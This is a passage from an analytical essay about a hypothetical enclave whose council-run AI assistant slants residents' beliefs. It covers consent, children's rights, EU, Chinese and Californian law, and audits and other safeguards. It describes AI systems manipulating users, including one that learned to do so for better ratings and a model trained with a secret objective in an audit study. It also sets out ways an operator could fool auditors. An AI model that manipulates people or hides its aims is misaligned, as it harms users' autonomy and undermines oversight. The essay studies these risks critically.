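An inspector who asked members whether the valley was good for them would get answers that the assistant had helped to form. In *This Perfect Day*, people approve of their monthly treatments partly because the treatments influence what they think.

Suppose the inspector begins by thinking it equally likely that a community is good or bad for its members. In an ordinary town, 90% of residents would praise a good community and 40% would praise a bad one. (The numbers are invented.) If a resident chosen at random praises the town, the chance that it is good rises to

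0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%

Now suppose that an assistant can persuade 85% of residents to praise even a bad community. The same praise would raise the chance only to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.85) ≈ 51%

An inspector who hears residents of a four-thousand-person enclave praise their AI assistant learns almost nothing from it, because the assistant may have caused the praise. Asking every resident would help only if the inspector already knew how much praise the assistant could produce.

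Upbringing and culture shape everyone's judgement, including the inspector's, as defenders of the valley could point out. But in an open society those influences come from many people who want different things, while in an enclave most come from an operator with a stake in what members conclude. This difference is one of degree, so members' approval becomes weaker evidence as a community comes closer to being an enclave.

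### Three ways to repair consent

Daniel's decision in the city is better evidence than anything he says now, because the assistant hadn't yet had a chance to influence him. But he agreed to the assistant as it was five years ago. The council may have changed the model and its instructions several times since, and if it asks him to renew his consent, the assistant will have had years to influence his answer. He also couldn't have known what it would be like to stop missing the city. His original consent would be worth less if an AI recruiter had manipulated him into giving it. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they disagree about what counts as manipulation.

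The council could instead pay for each member to spend a year in the city with a different assistant, and then ask whether they wanted to come back. This comes close to Elster's test for adaptive preferences. A year might be long enough for the effects of persuasion to fade, since most faded within months in the experiments. But somebody has to choose the alternative, and a lonely year in a rented room is an unfair comparison with home. The city also has its own feeds and advertisements, so a member who came to prefer it might have adapted again. Carroll and colleagues had similar difficulty defining what it means to serve someone whose preferences change.

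A standing right to leave has the advantage that no one needs to decide which of Daniel's preferences are really his. Nozick and Kukathas rely on this protection. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, object that people must be capable of leaving, so it isn't enough that nobody stops them at the border. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, accepts that the nature and scope of the right depend on the group, the surrounding society and the person's position. Someone with savings and a sister in the city can leave much more easily than someone with neither.

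People can also lose the practical ability to leave without anyone breaking a rule. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes an association that shuns certain people and also shuns any member who refuses to join in. Each person is only choosing whom to associate with, but together they can leave someone with nobody to turn to.

A state could help people who wanted to leave, but it would need money. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas objects that the taxes for Nozick's minimal state might destroy communities that produce little surplus. A state that guaranteed exit would also have to decide how much help to give, and so how far to interfere in the communities it was supposed to leave alone.

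Even a well-funded right to leave helps only people who want to leave, and an AI assistant can influence whether they do. Closed communities of the past also kept many members through family ties, which money to leave doesn't replace. If nobody leaves a community, it may be a very good place to live, or its AI may be very effective at keeping members from wanting to leave.

Each of these repairs depends on some influence that the operator doesn't control, such as a decision made before joining, a year elsewhere or a friend outside. A council that wanted its members' consent to count for more would therefore have to make the valley less of an enclave. Daniel's consent already counts for a fair amount, because he decided in the city, knows about the slant and has lived elsewhere for most of his life. Outsiders may think he chose badly, but they have little reason to overrule him unless the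 council has hidden other kinds of influence from him.

### Children

None of this applies to Ruth's son. He made no decision before he came under the assistant's influence, he has seen no alternatives and, at nine, he is too young to leave.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that children have some rights that they can't use until they grow up, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation. Adults hold these rights in trust until then. A parent can violate them in advance by making sure the child will have no real choice as an adult.

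No upbringing can keep every option open. A child who spends ten years learning the violin has less time for gymnastics, and a child whose parents expose her to every religion will never know what it is like to grow up inside one. Feinberg's right to an open future is more plausible if it requires a reasonable range of options rather than as many as possible, but people disagree about what is reasonable. The valley's founders would say that a boy who can choose between farming, carpentry and teaching has enough options.

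*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats the United States Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) as a test case for this right. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Two Amish fathers and one from a related Mennonite church refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade. The Court ruled for the parents on the ground of religious freedom, by 6 votes to 1 according to Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*.

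Wisconsin argued that some of the children might later leave the Amish and need an education. According to Casebriefs, the Court called this highly speculative and thought that farming skills and habits of hard work would serve any who left well. It also gave weight to the Amish record as a successful and law-abiding community.

Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had concentrated on the parents' rights. He thought the courts should hear from the children themselves, and only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own beliefs. Buss's *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* begins with this challenge and with the possibility that an Amish child might want to go to high school. Asking children is better than not asking them, but the consent problem is at its worst with a child's answer. If a judge asked Ruth's son whether he wanted to go to school in the city, the boy would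 have to base his answer almost entirely on what the assistant had taught him.

The ruling gives the valley's council less support than it might hope for. *Yoder* concerned only a year or two of schooling for teenagers who had finished eighth grade, while the assistant has been a teacher, librarian and companion to Ruth's son for much of his life. The Amish could also point to centuries of experience with their way of raising children, but no community has raised even one generation with an AI system in this role.

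Parents normally shape their children's beliefs, and a state that tried to prevent this would do more harm than most parents do. The better objection to the council is that it leaves the boy no independent adult, book or classmate from whom he could learn that people disagree. Daniel can't consent for children like him. If the valley lasts another forty years, most of its residents may have grown up there, and the argument from consent will apply to fewer of them each year.

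## Laws and designs meant to prevent control by AI

No government has written a law about AI enclaves. But if the valley were in the European Union, Ruth's sister could complain to a regulator that the council's assistant was discouraging Ruth from visiting. She wouldn't have to use the assistant herself, because anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the EU's AI Act may complain. This rule could help in a community whose members see nothing wrong, but Ruth's sister would have trouble winning.

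### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans some kinds of manipulative AI. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
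3. The techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if no person intends the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate people because it earns them better ratings, as the small Llama model did with its simulated users. The ban could cover an assistant that had learned from residents' ratings to keep Ruth at home. But the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the supplier has taken suitable precautions.

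True statements can also break the rule. The guidelines draw on European consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if the way a seller presents it distorts people's decisions. A year of accurate stories about layoffs might be misleading by that standard.

The fourth condition, harm, is the hardest to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it counts for more if it is lasting, affects many people or affects vulnerable people. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so raises the risk of suicide. The ban does not cover a companion app that is merely more engaging because it seems human. The Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly, since a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

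The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this a high threshold with some very subjective elements. It points out that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. The same gap would protect much of what the council does, because a false belief about the city isn't in itself one of the listed harms. Missing one visit to her sister wouldn't do Ruth significant harm either, but ten years without contact might, especially if she became depressed.

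Consent makes the case even weaker. The European Commission says a language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about them and people freely agree to take part. The council could defend the slanted news it gives Daniel in the same way, but not any influence it had hidden from him.

Children have more protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the system impaired an informed decision. The guidelines' example is a system that simulates human emotions and fosters an unhealthy attachment in children. The ban still requires significant harm, but the Commission accepts that a harm too small to count for adults may count for a child. The law would protect Ruth's son more easily than Daniel. The council couldn't avoid the ban by using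 a free, open-source model, because the exemption for such models doesn't extend to the bans.

Nobody yet knows how well the bans work. They have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published that May, found that most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because they had little experience with it. Members of the public and organisations had raised concerns about AI companions and addictive design, and the Commission promised to monitor both.

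The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the changes added two prohibitions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they also postponed the duties on many high-risk systems until December 2027. The ban on manipulation remains in force.

### Companion rules in China and California

China has rules aimed directly at emotional attachment to AI. They took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), on a Chinese government website. In City-Yuwa's translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to offer the public continuing emotional interaction.

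China requires providers of AI companion services to address emotional risks, limit excessive use and give users more control over their conversation records, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*. Providers face additional limits on what they may show minors. App stores must check that providers have filed the required paperwork, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

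The rules exclude question-answering services, work assistants, education and research. They would probably cover the hour Ruth spends talking about her sister, but not her son's history lesson. If the council split the assistant into a companion, a tutor and a news reader, the rules would not cover most of its influence on what people believe.

No study has measured the effect of the Chinese rules. Limits on excessive use may not prevent attachment, because participants in Kirk's trial grew attached to an AI they used for only a few minutes a day. A limit strict enough to prevent that would also stop most ordinary use.

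California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators to tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to publish a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that part.

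The parts that survived deal with crises and with people who mistake a machine for a person, which Ruth has never done. The right to sue might be more useful in an enclave, because someone who had left could sue without the council's permission, though only over a breach of one of the law's specific duties.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded values and procedural defence"), Xin (2026) compares a draft of the Chinese rules with laws in California and New York. Xin says the American laws let people decide how close they get to an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and expects companies to build social values into their products. The Chinese approach could protect Daniel from a dependence he didn't foresee, whereas the American one would not intervene in his case. But under the Chinese approach, the government would choose the values that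 replaced the council's.

### What developers promise

Developers have their own rules about influence, and these apply wherever their models run. OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, models should not steer people towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasising one point of view. OpenAI also says it won't allow anyone to use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

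The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance on Claude, the company's AI, if the person would approve of it on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while encouraging them to have other support too. Under the constitution's test for manipulation, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

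Both companies let a business that uses their models restrict subjects and set a tone, so the council could probably have its assistant speak warmly of the valley under either company's rules. The remark about Ruth's sister would be harder to justify under Anthropic's test, because the assistant would have to tell Ruth that the council wanted her at home. The constitution also lists protections that a business can't remove. One is that Claude should always tell people what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, but Ruth has no other source to turn to.

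A model may not follow the rules written for it. Sharma and colleagues found a few conversations in which Claude risked distorting the user's picture of reality, though these took place a month before Anthropic published this version of the constitution. A council that retrained a downloaded model could ignore both documents.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe capabilities dangerous enough to require extra precautions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

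OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction five months earlier, in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Persuasion had been one of four tracked risks in the first version, from 2023, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk on it. The company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. By "severe" it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations into misuse.

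The decision was defensible, because most of the shifts in the persuasion experiments faded within months and a framework that tracked every harm would do little to prevent catastrophes. But evidence of how well models can persuade has grown since then. In the contest with canvassers and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Without the category, no result on a persuasion test would oblige OpenAI to add safeguards before releasing a model.

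Neither framework was designed for a place as small as the valley. An operator could spend decades controlling what four thousand people believed without coming near OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and probably without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

### Designs that expose or limit influence

Other safeguards change the product or its market. Each addresses a different part of the problem, but a determined council could get around most of them.

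| Design | What it acts on | What the council could do |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | Hidden instructions | Slant the assistant through training or its sources instead |
| Outside audit | Bias in the answers, whatever its origin | Show the auditors a different version |
| AI label | Mistaking a machine for a person | Nothing, because residents already know |
| Shorter, slower replies | The number of claims in a conversation | Repeat the lesson every day |
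| Several providers | Dependence on one source | Block the others, or teach people to distrust them |
| Portable data | The trouble of switching | Make sure there is nothing to switch to |

A published prompt helped outsiders explain the second Grok incident of 2025, in which the chatbot made its "MechaHitler" posts. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts by then, so outsiders could read that Grok had instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But everybody could already see the fault in the posts. A published prompt would be more valuable if it revealed a slant that nobody had noticed, though readers also need a way to confirm that the company is using the prompt it has published.

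Audits can find a bias whatever its source, but their success depends on how much access the auditors have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

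An ordinary slant is easier to find. Suppose an auditor asks the valley's assistant matching questions about the valley and the city, and independent raters judge which answer is more favourable. Without a slant, the valley should win half the time. If the slant is strong enough for it to win 60% of the time, about 200 pairs of questions would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. A rare behaviour takes far more work. If it appeared in one answer in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it even once:

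1 − 0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.95

Labels are the easiest safeguard to adopt, and the law increasingly requires them. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). But studies have not found that labels make AI less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI wrote the messages, some that a human expert did, and others saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although about 95% of those who saw one believed it. Cheng's experiments on flattery and Salvi's on book sales also found that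 labels gave little or no protection.

A label that named the operator's interest might work better, since ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was biased. A note that the council chose this morning's stories could help Ruth more than a note that software is reading them. But warnings about bias did not help people writing with a biased assistant, so the benefit may be small.

Slowing an AI down can also make it less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. People stayed for just as many exchanges, so a company might not lose much engagement. But a parent asking about a child's fever would not want to wait. A rule could apply the limit only to political subjects, but then someone would have to decide which subjects were political.

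Rival providers let people compare answers, which is the check an enclave most obviously lacks. A right to take one's data elsewhere is meant to make switching between them easier. European data protection law already lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company, in a form that another company's software can read. This would include Ruth's messages but generally not the conclusions the assistant had drawn from them. Kirk's trial suggests that Ruth's attachment depends little on that record, so moving it might not make the old assistant much easier to leave. Moving it would also give a second operator everything she had told the assistant about her sister.

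### Proposals for answers that people can check

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of reforms. One is that an AI system should keep an audit trail for its claims, showing what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would change its conclusion. If Ruth asked why the assistant thought her sister had been unhappy, the audit trail might show her that it was relying on one remark made during a quarrel.

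They also suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have checked, kept by libraries, universities and museums. A copy in the valley that the council couldn't edit would let Ruth's son compare the assistant's history of the founders with the founders' own letters. Other proposals include signed records of who produced a piece of content, public logs of important changes to a model, and systems that no single organisation owns. If the valley used a system with no single owner, it would no longer be an enclave.

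The paper proposes these measures but doesn't test them. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations today's models give may be plausible stories made up afterwards, and that research suggests people may trust a system more just because it offers an explanation. They also acknowledge that records of who wrote what could help a government watch its citizens. They suggest testing whether a whole information system can correct itself by simulating a social network of AI agents in which somebody tries to delete the evidence of a historical event, then checking whether the others notice and repair the damage.

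A founding community could adopt most of these measures voluntarily. A council confident in its way of life might welcome them, since the Ohio Amish kept nearly all their children in the community while working beside outsiders. Councils with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree, and someone would have to force them to comply.

### Resilience, and the power to police belief

Some protection can come from outside the AI system. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and urge governments to reform their institutions. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. If they are right, societies may have time to prepare.

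For the valley, resilience might mean a county nurse who visits every household, a library van, and a school exam that teachers from elsewhere mark in person. None of these requires access to the assistant's weights or prompt. They would give Ruth and her son regular contact with people who don't get their news from the council, and would work against several kinds of influence, including kinds that no law has defined. But a council could tell its members to stay indoors when the van came. The expected benefit is also an inference from studies of closed groups, where outside ties are important, and nobody has tested such measures against a persuasive AI.

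Forcing a council to cooperate raises a harder problem. To enforce a ban on manipulation in the valley, officials would have to read the assistant's instructions, perhaps inspect residents' conversations, decide which influences were legitimate and order the council to change the rest. A government with this power over every closed community could also remove any belief it disliked from their assistants, which would make it an operator itself, with influence over far more people than the valley's four thousand.

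The Chinese rules that limit emotional dependence on AI are also meant to safeguard national security, and the same government decides what models may say about its leaders. The European law restrains the state less firmly than it restrains others. It doesn't cover AI used only for national security, and each country decides whether its regulators may fine public bodies.

Even honest inspectors would make mistakes. Suppose a country has 1,000 closed communities, ten of which manipulate their members through AI. (The numbers are invented.) If inspectors caught nine of the ten and wrongly accused only 5% of the others, they would accuse about 50 innocent communities. More than four out of five accusations would be false, and many would probably be against unpopular religions.

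Regulators could check how an assistant operates without judging what it teaches, just as democracies already inspect religious schools and prosecute fraud in churches without deciding which doctrines are true. An inspector can find out whether the assistant blocks calls from people who have left the enclave, whether it reports residents who look up bus times, and whether children ever meet an adult from outside. Courts and an agency independent of the government could further limit the inspector's powers.

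Rules of this kind would be worth having even in a community that everyone chose to join, because they protect members who change their minds. But the rules wouldn't stop the council from slanting the morning news. To prevent that, an official would have to decide what counts as fair news about the city.
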